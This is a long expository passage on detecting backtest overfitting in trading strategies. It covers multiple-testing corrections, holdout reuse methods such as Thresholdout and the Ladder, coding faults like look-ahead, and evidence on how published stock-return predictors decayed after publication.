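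The method can distinguish between backtests that look similarly good. Bailey and colleagues applied it to their search for a monthly trading rule on random prices, in which the best of 8,800 rules had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The probability of backtest overfitting was 55%, and about 53% of the in-sample winners had negative Sharpe ratios on the other half of the data. They then created a second price series with a real rise at the start of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was not much higher, at 1.54, but the probability of backtest overfitting fell to 13%.

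A sound selection scores 0% on this scale, but a worthless one should score about 50%, not 100%. If every trial is worthless, the two halves of the data are unrelated, so the winner in one half should fall below the median in the other about half the time. The 55% on random prices is therefore close to what luck gives. Bailey and colleagues got results near 100% in a simulation of 100 worthless trials, but they had set each trial's Sharpe ratio over the whole period to exactly zero, which forces the in-sample winner to do badly on the other half.

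The same adjustment weakens Bailey and colleagues' test of the method's accuracy. They compared its estimates with two independent calculations and found an average error of 2.1 percentage points. Both calculations used trials with the same forced reversal, so the close agreement shows that the procedure computes its target correctly in that artificial setting, but it is weaker evidence about real trials. The large number of splits also makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Bailey and colleagues put the standard error at under half a percentage point with 16 blocks, but their formula assumes independent observations, and the 12,870 splits all reuse the same few years of prices.

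A high figure can also come from good strategies. If all the trials have the same strong edge, the in-sample winner is no better than the others and lands below the median out of sample half the time. A developer can also easily lower the figure by adding trials that are sure to fail, which pushes the median down so that the winner clears it more often. Bailey and colleagues warn against this and against searching for strategies that optimize the measure, since the search would then overfit it.

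### The Reality Check and Hansen's test

Halbert White's Reality Check, published in 2000, also uses the full return history of every trial, but it produces a conventional p-value. It relies mainly on the bootstrap, which creates artificial histories by drawing at random from the real one. Sullivan and colleagues used the Reality Check for their 7,846 Dow Jones rules.

The analyst first records the highest average return over the benchmark among all the strategies, then builds a new history of the original length by drawing blocks of consecutive days, with repeats allowed. Every strategy gets the same days, so strategies that moved together in the real data still do. The analyst then subtracts each strategy's original average from its average on the new history, which removes any real edge and leaves only luck, and records the largest difference. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the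 p-value is the share of these largest differences that exceed the actual best result.

The method therefore needs no estimate of how many trials are effectively independent, but it takes a lot of computing. Pav thinks it is impractical for hundreds or thousands of strategies, although Sullivan and colleagues managed it on 1990s computers.

White's calculation treats every strategy as if it exactly matched the benchmark, including those that lost money steadily for years. A volatile losing strategy can then produce many of the largest differences in the artificial histories, so a developer who adds enough bad strategies can make a good one look statistically insignificant.

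Peter Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability changes White's reality check in two ways. It divides each strategy's lead over the benchmark by that lead's standard error, so volatile strategies no longer dominate, and it excludes strategies that fall more than $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ standard errors below the benchmark, which are too poor to be plausible contenders. For $n = 1{,}250$ daily returns, the cut-off is 1.98 standard errors, which would exclude any strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio below about −0.89. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026), which grades backtests on several such tests, describes Hansen's as the less conservative of the two.

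Pav tested a simplified version of Hansen's adjustment on simulated returns. The adjustment greatly improved the chance of detecting one good strategy among 99 losing ones, but made little difference when all 100 were equally good. It therefore helps most when a developer's search has produced many clear failures.

### Higher hurdles and haircuts

The bootstrap needs returns that outsiders rarely have. Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* (2013) presents a correction that needs only the Sharpe ratio, the length of the record and an assumed number of trials. The method converts the Sharpe ratio into a t-statistic and then a p-value, raises the p-value to allow for the other trials, and converts the result back into a Sharpe ratio. The percentage reduction in the Sharpe ratio is called the haircut.

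For independent trials, the adjusted p-value is

$$p_M = 1 - (1 - p_S)^N,$$

where $p_S$ is the p-value from a single test. In their example, 20 years of monthly returns with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 give a single p-value of 0.0008. With 200 trials this becomes 0.15, the p-value that a single test would give to a ratio of 0.32. The haircut is nearly 60%.

The same steps give an adjusted p-value of about 3.5% for the strategy with a ratio of 1.6, the best of 100 trials. This is twice the 1.8% in the table above because Harvey and Liu count extreme losses as well as extreme gains. The strategy passes at the 5% level, and its ratio after the haircut is about 0.94.

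Many investors simply halve any backtested Sharpe ratio. Harvey and Liu object that this is too lenient on weak results and too harsh on strong ones. They applied their correction to three well-known stock strategies, assuming 50 trials for each. The Sharpe ratio for buying stocks with high earnings relative to their price fell from 0.43 to 0.21. The ratio for momentum, which means buying recent winners and selling recent losers, fell from 0.67 to 0.54. The ratio for betting against beta, which favours stocks that move less than the market, fell from 0.78 to 0.72. This last drop was small partly because the strategy has a longer record. Its t-statistic of 7.29 implies about 87 years of data, compared with just under 50 for the other two.

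A ratio after a haircut is the ratio that would have been equally surprising in a single test, not a forecast. The James–Stein estimator estimates the true ratio, and it gives a very different answer for the same example. The 100 trials had a standard deviation of 0.45, almost exactly what noise alone would produce over five years, so if they averaged zero, the estimator would shrink the winner from 1.6 to about 0.04. It assumes that true ratios follow something like a normal distribution, so it suits a search among variations on one idea. The haircut is easier to defend if the developer thinks that one strategy may be real and the rest worthless.

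The independence formula is the simplest adjustment. Harvey and Liu compare three others on six strategies with p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06, five of which are below 0.05. Two of these adjustments, the Bonferroni and Holm methods, limit the chance of making even one false discovery. Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by six, which leaves only the first strategy significant. Holm multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five and so on, stopping at the first failure, which leaves two strategies significant.

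The third method, named after Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli, limits the expected share of false discoveries among the strategies that pass. It multiplies the i-th smallest p-value by 6 × 2.45/i, where 2.45 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6 and allows for any pattern of correlation. The fourth p-value becomes 0.0496, just under the 0.05 cutoff, so it passes along with the three smaller ones. Harvey and Liu prefer this method for investments. They argue that preventing every error makes sense for a space mission, but that an asset manager can tolerate a few bad strategies among many good ones.

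The same reasoning gives hurdles for new strategies, meaning the lowest returns that would be statistically significant. Harvey, Liu and Zhu had counted at least 316 factors that researchers had tested as explanations of stock returns, and Harvey and Liu calculated hurdles for 300 tests. With 20 years of monthly data and annual volatility of 10%, a strategy tested alone needs to earn 4.4% a year. Harvey and Liu's preferred method raises this to 7.4%, and the Bonferroni correction raises it to 8.4%. The corresponding t-statistics are about 2, 3.3 and 3.8.

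### Pav's test for the selected strategy

A low p-value from White's test supports the conclusion that at least one strategy in the group beats the benchmark, but the developer wants to know whether the strategy that ranked first does. In 2019, Pav adapted a general method for inference after selection to this problem.

The idea is to accept that the strategy won and ask how surprising its score is given that fact. A winner must have scored above the runner-up, so scores below the runner-up's are impossible and drop out of the calculation. For independent strategies with no edge, the p-value is

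$$p = \frac{1 - \Phi(z_1)}{1 - \Phi(z_2)},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the scores of the winner and the runner-up in standard errors. When strategies are correlated, the lower limit also depends on their correlations with the winner.

Suppose the winner has a ratio of 1.6 over five years and the runner-up scored 1.0, about what the second-best of 100 worthless strategies would score. The p-value is 1.4%. If the runner-up had scored 1.5, the p-value would rise to about 43%, although the winner's own record is the same. The number of trials doesn't appear in the formula and matters only because more trials tend to produce a stronger runner-up. A developer could hide the 98 weakest trials without changing the p-value, but hiding the runner-up would change it a great deal.

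Because of this dependence, the test often misses a real edge when many strategies are good. Pav simulated 100 strategies over four years, all with a true Sharpe ratio of about 2.4, and the test detected an edge in the winner only about half the time. It did well when one strategy was good and the others lost money. When half the strategies were good, a bad strategy that won by luck rarely passed the test. Such winners passed the rival tests too often, because those tests were detecting the good strategies elsewhere in the group.

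In Pav's example with real data, healthcare had the highest annual Sharpe ratio of five American industry portfolios from 1927 to 2018, at 0.67, just ahead of consumer goods at 0.65. Without correcting for the choice of the best portfolio, one can be 95% confident that healthcare's true ratio is above 0.50. The Bonferroni method lowers that bound to 0.42, and Pav's method lowers it to 0.25. The top two portfolios are so close that it is hard to tell whether healthcare's lead means anything, but 92 years of data leave little doubt that both had positive returns. Pav regards the method's low power as a reason to improve it.

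### Objections and replies

Developers rarely record how many strategies they tried, and anyone can defeat these corrections by selectively omitting trials. A rough count still helps, because the luck threshold rises slowly with the number of trials. In the example above, it is 1.37 for 500 trials and 1.47 for 1,000. Large errors do matter, since reporting 10 trials instead of 1,000 would raise the deflated Sharpe ratio from 61% to 97%.

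Software can count the strategies tried. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) runs every strategy that its AI agents propose through a single evaluation program, which logs each one, and *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) applies the deflation during the search. A complete count can make the luck threshold very high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) recorded 545 trials and had only 139 days of test data, so its threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and none of its strategies came close.

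If the history is lost, the 2026 revision offers a threshold that doesn't require the number of trials. The user supplies the share of strategies that are real, the Sharpe ratio of a typical real one and an acceptable rate of false discoveries. In an example from skills.sh, with 5% of strategies real, a typical monthly ratio of 0.4 and 24 months of data, the threshold is a monthly ratio of 0.76. The first two inputs are as hard to check as the number of trials, and published results can't easily supply them. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022) estimates a low rate of false findings, but López de Prado and Fabozzi prove in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance* (2026) that reported in-sample statistics alone cannot identify that rate after a hidden search.

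When trials are correlated, even a complete count overstates the number of independent strategies tried. The bootstrap tests account for this correlation directly. The deflated Sharpe ratio can account for it through V, the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials. Similar trials have similar Sharpe ratios, so V is small and the threshold falls. If all pairs of trials have the same correlation, this adjustment is exactly right when V is used with the full number of trials.

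*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested 901 rules for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.423, which means it was slightly below the Sharpe ratio expected from the best rule by luck alone. If the 901 rules had been independent, that threshold would have been over three standard errors, and a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 should have missed it by much more. The rules were therefore probably correlated.

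Other users replace the number of trials with an estimate of the effective number. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* does this and takes V from the theoretical error of a single Sharpe ratio. This is consistent, whereas combining a reduced count with the observed spread of all the trials would correct for the same correlation twice and make the test too easy to pass. The observed spread also includes real differences between strategies. If some strategies are truly good and others truly bad, V stays large however much data there is, and the threshold never falls to zero.

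Strict hurdles also reject real strategies. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has an expected t-statistic of 2.24 after five years. It would pass the ordinary hurdle of 1.96 about 61% of the time, a hurdle of 3.3 about 14% of the time, and the Bonferroni hurdle of 3.8 only about 6% of the time. After 20 years, it would pass the Bonferroni hurdle about 76% of the time. Harvey and Liu argue that the hurdle should depend on the cost of each kind of error, which is why they tolerate a fixed share of false discoveries. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) argues that a rule for accepting strategies needs to be tested too, including by counting the good strategies it rejects. The trade-off is severe for short records whatever the method, and an investor with five years of data may do better to put a little money into several candidates than to insist on proof for one.

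None of these corrections detects look-ahead. They test whether a score is too high to be luck, and a strategy that uses tomorrow's prices can pass that test legitimately. Bailey and colleagues state that their procedure does not check whether a backtest is correct. The five-day Dow rule passed White's test easily, despite its unrealistic trades at the closing price. A flawed trial can also distort the results of sound ones by inflating V, so *What survives honest evaluation?* left a planted "oracle" strategy out of its log. More data makes the problem worse. A flaw that adds 1 to the annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy gives an expected t-statistic of 2.2 after five years and 4.5 after 20, enough to pass every hurdle in this literature.

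## Holdout periods, tested where the truth is known

A holdout avoids the problem of counting trials. Suppose a developer picks the best of a million worthless strategies on prices up to 2020, then tests only that one on later prices. Its expected Sharpe ratio there is zero, the same as for a strategy picked at random, because its luck in the earlier data doesn't carry over. This works only if the holdout plays no part in the choice. Nobody knows a strategy's true edge in a real market, so the cleanest tests of holdouts use artificial data in which the experimenter sets the edge.

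### Four ways of holding data back

A single holdout is usually the most recent stretch of data, and the developer tests on it only once. This protects against selection on the earlier data, but it leaves less data for development and tests the strategy on only one period of market history.

Walk-forward testing repeats the holdout test over successive periods. The developer fits a strategy on data from 2010 to 2015 and tests it on 2016, then refits it on data through 2016 and tests it on 2017. The test years together form one long record. Every decision uses only earlier data, as it would in live trading, but the early tests rely on strategies fitted to only a few years of data.

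Cross-validation splits the data into blocks and tests on each block in turn, training on all the others, including later ones. In markets, this can leak information from the test block into training. If a model learns to predict returns over the next 20 days, the correct answer for a training day just before the test block depends on prices inside that block. Purged cross-validation removes such days from training. It usually also removes a short period after the test block, called an embargo, because moving averages computed there still include test prices.

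López de Prado's combinatorial purged cross-validation holds out several blocks of data at a time. With six blocks and two held out, there are 15 splits, and each block serves as test data in five of them. The developer can therefore assemble five complete test histories and see how much the result depends on the training data. The five histories share the same prices, so they provide much less evidence than five independent ones would. This method refits the strategy on each split, whereas the splitting used to estimate the probability of backtest overfitting only ranks finished strategies.

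None of these methods limits how often a developer can use it. Someone who runs a walk-forward test, dislikes the result, changes a setting and runs it again has started to choose settings based on their performance in the test years.

### An untouched holdout on random prices

Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, ran 400 searches for the best monthly trading rule on random prices, much like the earlier search through 8,800 rules. Half of the searches covered 55,000 rules each. They then tested each winning rule on fresh random prices. The Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 in-sample and on zero out-of-sample, so testing on new data removed the whole effect of the search without any correction for the number of rules tried.

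Individual results still vary. On five years of new prices, about 13% of worthless winners would show a ratio above 0.5.

Bailey and colleagues warn that the holdout method does not control for the number of trials, and elsewhere call it "unreliable and inaccurate" for investment backtests. The warning applies to a developer who tests many strategies on the holdout and keeps whichever pass, but not to one who uses the holdout once, for one strategy. About one worthless strategy in 6,200 reaches a Sharpe ratio of 1 in each of two separate five-year periods, so a search through 55,000 independent ones would find about nine. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) compares this to testing a useless headache pill in many colours. If each test has a 5% false positive rate, about one colour in 20 will appear to work.

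### How a holdout wears out

Repeated use does more damage when each result shapes the next strategy. Suppose a developer tests 20 independent, worthless signals on a five-year holdout and learns only whether each one gained or lost money. Picking the best of the 20 would give an expected score of 1.87 standard errors, or a Sharpe ratio of about 0.84. The developer can do better by combining all 20, reversing the ones that lost. Each signal then has an expected score of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ standard errors. Averaging k independent signals keeps the mean return but divides the volatility by $\sqrt{k}$, so the combination scores

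$$0.80\sqrt{k} = 0.80\sqrt{20} \approx 3.6 \text{ standard errors},$$

which is a Sharpe ratio of 1.6 on the holdout. The true ratio is zero. A correction for 20 trials, or even 21, would remove only about half of the inflation, because the developer built the final strategy from the holdout's answers.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the same effect on a larger scale. Its experiment used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1. Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in each, then let up to 500 of them vote on the label. With 500 attributes, the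 classifier was over 63% accurate on both the training set and the holdout.

The check failed because about 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both filters by chance. Their correlation with the label on the holdout averages only about 0.015, but the mean of their combined vote is 0.34 standard deviations toward the correct label, and a normal variable with that mean has the right sign 63% of the time. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes were slightly informative, the best possible classifier is right about 61% of the time, which is below the apparent accuracy of the worthless classifier.

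### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that sits between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst submits an idea, and the program compares the idea's average scores on the training set and the holdout. If the two differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

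The technique of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any single record. If no answer depends much on any one case in the holdout, the analyst can't tune a strategy to chance patterns in the holdout. With a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout stopped the overfitting in the first experiment and still let the analyst find a good classifier in the second.

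It's much less useful for a trader. The proof assumes independent cases from one unchanging distribution, and the guarantee needs a lot of data. Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 1.4 million cases to guarantee, with 95% confidence and a budget of one failure, that the scores of 100 ideas, each between 0 and 1, are all accurate to within 0.1. They say the constants in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with far fewer cases. But even its 10,000 holdout cases correspond to 40 years of daily returns.

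In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler program for prediction contests such as those on Kaggle, where teams submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The program shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a team can receive only a limited number of new scores, which limits how much the team can learn about the hidden answers.

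To test the Ladder, Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard backed by 4,000 random yes/no labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than half, and combines them by majority vote, much like the developer with 20 signals. On an ordinary leaderboard, k submissions inflate the score by an amount that grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$, where n is the number of labels. By this reasoning, 400 random submissions would produce an apparent accuracy of about 57%. The Ladder's maximum error grows only as

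$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 raises the ordinary leaderboard's inflation about tenfold, unless it nears its ceiling first, but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 11%. In the experiment, the ordinary leaderboard's score became badly inflated, while the Ladder's stayed close to the true score.

The Ladder hides small real improvements. A version without a preset margin requires a submission to beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. For two trading strategies with equal volatility and a correlation of 0.9, that is a Sharpe ratio difference of about 0.2 on a five-year holdout. The Ladder also gives less protection if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion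 to the number of accounts. An investment firm that gives ten research teams separate access to one holdout has the same problem.

Holdout reuse doesn't always do this much harm. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle photo-quality contest, they found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. They suggest that analysts who use a holdout only to check whether their latest version clearly beats the last one already behave as the Ladder requires.

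### Comparisons in synthetic markets

In *Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era*, Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024) compared the main testing methods on simulated prices with fluctuating volatility, sudden jumps, short bursts of trend and switches between market regimes. Combinatorial purged cross-validation did best, with the lowest probability of backtest overfitting and the best deflated Sharpe statistics. Walk-forward testing was the weakest at preventing false discoveries, and its results varied more over time. Purged and ordinary cross-validation performed about equally well.

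This is a good reason to use the combinatorial method to compare models during development, since it gets more tests out of the same data, but it's weaker evidence about the final test before trading. In a simulation, the same equations generate the early and late prices, so training on later blocks gives a model an unfair advantage only through direct overlap. In a real market, later data can also reveal how conditions changed. The two measures of success are also estimates of overfitting and have the weaknesses already described.

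Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, gives a more favourable view of walk-forward testing. On simulated returns with no predictability, the best in-sample score keeps rising as the search gets larger, but that strategy's walk-forward score does not. This result holds only if the developer makes every choice, including how to scale the data, before seeing the test period. Arian and colleagues' ranking doesn't contradict this, because an unbiased test can still be noisy enough to pass a bad strategy.

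Nikolopoulos uses such simulations to check the research process itself. The developer runs the whole procedure, from raw data to simulated trades, on unpredictable artificial prices. If the procedure still shows a significant walk-forward profit, something in it is faulty. One variant adds the small back-and-forth movements that occur as trades alternate between buyers' and sellers' prices, which can look like a profitable pattern that nobody could trade. Standard tests on a single year of daily returns produce too many false positives, so this audit will sometimes reject a sound procedure. Nikolopoulos accepts this to keep the screening strict.

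More elaborate selection methods can also fail. The model confidence set procedure keeps every model it can't statistically distinguish from the best. *How hard is it to pick the right model?* tested it on a simple trading problem and found that it was not robust to multiple testing and needed a very strong signal to be useful.

### Flaws that a holdout shares with the backtest

A holdout gives no protection if the same faulty code processes both periods. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage different faults do. They backtested six kinds of model on large American and Chinese stocks, with walk-forward tests for each year from 2016 to 2024. The reference version computed its signals after the close and bought at the next day's open. They then changed one rule at a time and kept everything else fixed, including the stocks, the model, the test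 years and a trading cost of 0.05%. They don't know the true edge, but they know which fault they introduced.

The table shows the average change in the Sharpe ratio across four machine-learning models, each predicting returns over 5 and 20 days.

| Rule changed | US stocks | Chinese stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling averages include the next three days | +12.10 | +15.68 |
| Signal uses the full day's prices, but buys at that day's open | +12.04 | +15.94 |
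| Data scaled with averages from the whole period | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| Links between stocks estimated partly from later returns | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Signal uses the closing price and buys at that same close | +0.07 | +0.06 |

Without these faults, the Sharpe ratios of all six models ranged from −0.20 to 0.93. The two harmful faults raised them in nearly every model and year, even though every test year came after its training data. A simple momentum rule, which ranks stocks by their past 20-day return, served as a check. The first fault didn't change its Sharpe ratio because the rule uses no rolling averages. Buying at the day's open with knowledge of that day's close raised the ratio by between 5 and 6.

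A Sharpe ratio of 12 should make any developer look for a bug. The smaller faults are harder to notice, and their average effects don't show the range across individual models and markets, from −0.31 to +0.48. If a strategy's true ratio is zero and a fault adds 0.48, a developer could easily mistake the result for a modest edge.

Trading at the same close had only a small effect in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but for the Dow Jones rules, a one-day delay cut the best return from 17.2% to 7.8%. A likely reason for the difference is that Sullivan and colleagues searched through 7,846 rules for the best one, and this search favoured rules that gained most from the unrealistic timing. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed set of models and didn't select the one that benefited most. They also changed only one testing rule at a time, so their figures don't show how several small faults combine.

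### How long a holdout must be

Even a clean, untouched holdout needs enough data to distinguish an edge from luck. Over y years, a strategy's t-statistic varies around $SR\sqrt{y}$ with a standard deviation of about 1. After the 16 years that bring its expected t-statistic to 2, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 still has only about an even chance of passing a two-sided 5% test, which requires 1.96. To have an 80% chance, its expected t-statistic must be 0.84 higher than that, so

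$$y = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{SR}\right)^2,$$

which gives about 31 years.

| True Sharpe ratio | Years for an expected t of 2 | Years for an 80% chance of passing | Chance of passing with five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 | 20% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 7.8 | 61% |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 92% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 99% |

A strategy with no edge passes with a positive result 2.5% of the time. If one candidate in ten has a true ratio of 0.5 and the rest have no edge, more than half of the strategies that pass a five-year holdout will have no edge, even if the developer tests each one only once and reports every result.

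Holdouts are better at exposing exaggerated claims. If a backtest shows a Sharpe ratio of 1.6 and the strategy is worthless, about three years of new data give an 80% chance of rejecting 1.6 as the true ratio. Rejecting 1.6 doesn't establish whether the true ratio is 0 or 0.5. An investor would also expect some decline anyway, because the strategy was selected for its high backtest result.

A developer can also test a family of strategies together. Four uncorrelated strategies with true Sharpe ratios of 0.5 have a combined ratio of 1, so the combination needs under eight years of holdout data for an 80% chance of passing. A pass is evidence for the method that produced all four, but only weak evidence about which of them works. The strategies must be nearly uncorrelated, which is hard to achieve with variations on one idea.

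### What simulated markets leave out

Simulations still appeal to researchers, who can repeat them and change one thing at a time. CXO Advisory, summarising a case for testing on modelled prices, adds that resampling a finite history may never produce representative price paths. But a simulated market contains only what its designer put in. *Fake data can help backtesters, up to a point* lists some things that are hard to include, such as the motives of thousands of investors, the mechanics of trading and the effects of news. Simulating a thousand histories from ten years of real prices also adds no evidence about the market beyond those ten years. In *Quants should take care with synthetic data*, the applied mathematician Charles-Albert Lehalle warns that synthetic data create an illusion of certainty.

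The most important thing these simulations leave out is changing market conditions. In Bailey and colleagues' random-walk experiments, the new prices come from the same process as the old ones, so the whole fall from 0.9 to zero is due to selection. A simulation with regime switches is closer to reality, but its regimes usually follow fixed rules, and a real market can enter a state that the history doesn't contain.

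Simulated prices also don't normally respond when a strategy buys, and no competing trader discovers the same pattern and removes the profit. These experiments can therefore show that a testing method removes selection bias, but not how long a real edge will last.

This makes the 31-year holdout less useful than the formula implies. The formula assumes a constant edge, but a strategy could pass because of its first 15 years even if competitors had since removed the profit. Rink found that technical rules had almost stopped working in developed markets after 2002, which suggests that this is a practical concern. A five-year holdout is more relevant to current conditions, but four times out of five it would reject a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5.

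## Published strategies after publication

Strategies published in academic journals can be tested on real market data from after publication, which simulated prices can't provide. In most of these strategies, a researcher ranks stocks by some characteristic, such as recent growth in a company's assets, then buys the stocks at one end of the ranking and sells short those at the other. Researchers call the characteristic a predictor and the resulting portfolio a factor. The paper reports the portfolio's average return over a sample period that usually ends several years before publication. Anyone can later rebuild the portfolio from the paper's description and measure its return after that period.

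Nobody knows how many strategies the finance profession tried in order to find the published ones. *Scientific Outlook in Finance* describes how journals compete for citations and therefore favour significant results, so readers see a selected sample of the research.

### Three periods

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 papers and followed them to 2013. For most predictors, they bought the fifth of stocks that should do best according to the original paper and sold short the fifth that should do worst. They split the returns at the end of the original sample and again at the publication date on the journal's cover.

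| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Fall from the original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.58% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.26% | 58% |

The declines come from a regression that compares each predictor's returns with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from declines calculated from the averages.

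McLean and Pontiff use the middle period to separate overfitting from competition. Chance features of the original data stop helping as soon as the sample ends, so any loss from overfitting should appear in full from the next month. Competition should mostly come later, when investors read the paper. McLean and Pontiff attribute at most 26% of the original return to overfitting and similar statistical biases. They call this an upper bound because some investors see drafts, and their trading would also lower returns before publication. They attribute the other 32 percentage points of the decline to investors trading on published research.

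Other evidence also points to competition. Short interest is the share of a company's stock that investors have sold short. In the original samples, it was 0.14 percentage points higher among the stocks a strategy sells than among those it buys, and this gap grew by 0.32 points after publication. Returns after publication were lower for strategies whose stocks were cheap and easy to trade. A strategy's returns also began to move with those of other published strategies after publication, and nearly stopped moving with those of unpublished ones. A new group of investors trading all the published strategies could explain that change, which luck in old data can't.

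McLean and Pontiff also found that returns fell further for predictors with higher original returns, which they think could reflect either the selection of lucky results or trading by investors who learned of the predictors. The relation was almost as strong before publication as after it, so luck explains it at least as well as trading does.

### How reliable the split is

The 26% is much less certain than the 58%. The estimated fall in the middle period is 0.150 percentage points a month with a standard error of 0.077, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 52% of the original return. McLean and Pontiff mark the estimate as significant at the 1% level, but that standard error gives a p-value of about 5%. In an earlier draft covering 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff (2013) estimated the fall at about 10% before publication and 35% after.

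The timing of the decline also gives some evidence against overfitting as the explanation, because overfitting should lower returns as soon as the sample ends. McLean and Pontiff found no fall in the first 12 months after the sample, but returns were then lower by more than 0.2 percentage points a month until publication. A single year of returns is very noisy, though. Scaling the standard error from 56 months to 12 gives about 0.17 points, which is too large to rule out an immediate loss of half the original return.

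Trading by early readers probably doesn't explain all of the middle fall either. On average, papers appeared on SSRN, a website for working papers, only about a year before journal publication. To trade earlier than that, investors would have needed to hear of the result at a conference or find the pattern themselves.

The upper bound could even be too low. If a result disappears in new data during the years of review, the authors may drop the paper or a referee may reject it. The published papers would then have had some luck in the middle period too, which the design cannot detect.

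Returns might have fallen even without any papers, because trading became cheaper and hedge funds grew during the same decades. McLean and Pontiff allowed for this by comparing published and unpublished predictors in the same month. With this adjustment, returns fell 53% after publication and 31% before it, so about 22 percentage points of the fall are attributed to publication instead of 32.

### Strategies that nobody published

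A better control group is a set of strategies with no paper behind them. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) built one by computing 29,315 ratios from 242 accounting and market variables, with no theory about which should work. For each of about 200 published predictors, they selected every ratio with a t-statistic above 2 in the original paper's sample period, usually about 6,000 ratios. After the sample period, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the selected ratios kept 51%.

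They also mined data that should contain nothing useful. They sorted stocks by the first, second and third letters of their ticker symbols, which gave 3,160 long-short portfolios, and kept those with a t-statistic above 2. These portfolios then returned about zero on average. This is the result that overfitting alone produces on real prices, and the published predictors did far better. The ticker search was also much smaller than the accounting search, so the number of trials can't by itself determine how much of a return will survive. Whether the data contain real patterns matters at least as much.

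The mined ratios cast doubt on the idea that publication caused most of the remaining fall. If it did, ratios that nobody had written about should have kept more of their returns. One possible explanation is that many of them closely resemble published predictors, so investors trading on the published research would have weakened them too. When Chen and colleagues mined only data from 1963 to 1980, the best ratios measured things like asset growth and share issuance, which researchers published as predictors decades later. However, ratios with a correlation below 0.10 with the matching published strategy fell by about as much.

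A change across the whole market fits the evidence better. Chen and colleagues added a variable to their regression for the years after 2004. The average predictor lost about 60% of its original return in those years, and the separate fall at the end of the sample disappeared for the four fifths of predictors not attributed to risk in the original papers. The estimate of that separate fall has a standard error of 14.5 percentage points, so a post-sample loss of up to about 28% is still possible. The evidence is clearer for the ratios mined from data up to 1980, which on average kept their full return from 1981 to 2004, then earned only about 40% of it from 2005 to 2022. Overfitting would have lowered their returns soon after 1980. Cheaper trading, the internet and investors' growing use of research are all plausible causes of the later decline. Most of these mean more competition, but competition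 seems to have increased across the market rather than separately for each strategy when its paper came out.

Chen and colleagues found no sign that a good economic explanation protects against overfitting, as many researchers expect it to. The 36 predictors that the original papers explained as a reward for bearing risk lost 71% of their return, compared with 42% for the others, although the difference is only marginally significant. A December 2025 revision of the paper reached the same overall conclusion and found signs of an advantage over data mining only for predictors whose original papers took no position on the explanation.

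### Which strategies lost the most

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, looked for the causes by comparing strategies. Overfitting should cause the largest losses in complicated and fragile strategies, and competition in those that are easy to trade on a large scale. They rebuilt 72 strategies from American stock data and kept the 60 with an in-sample Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3. After publication, the average Sharpe ratio fell by 43%.

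The best predictor of the loss was the year of publication, which explained 30% of the variation between strategies. Each later year added about five percentage points to the fall. Three signs of overfitting also helped:

- The formula used more than two operations.
- The Sharpe ratio changed a lot when they removed a random 10% of the stocks.
- The Sharpe ratio depended heavily on the best 0.1% of observations.

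Together, the complexity and fragility measures explained another 15%. Strategies that traded larger and more liquid stocks lost more, which is consistent with competition, but size and liquidity added very little explanatory power once the regression included the other variables. A t-statistic below 3 was only a weak warning sign, which undercuts the case for screening strategies with a higher t-statistic hurdle.

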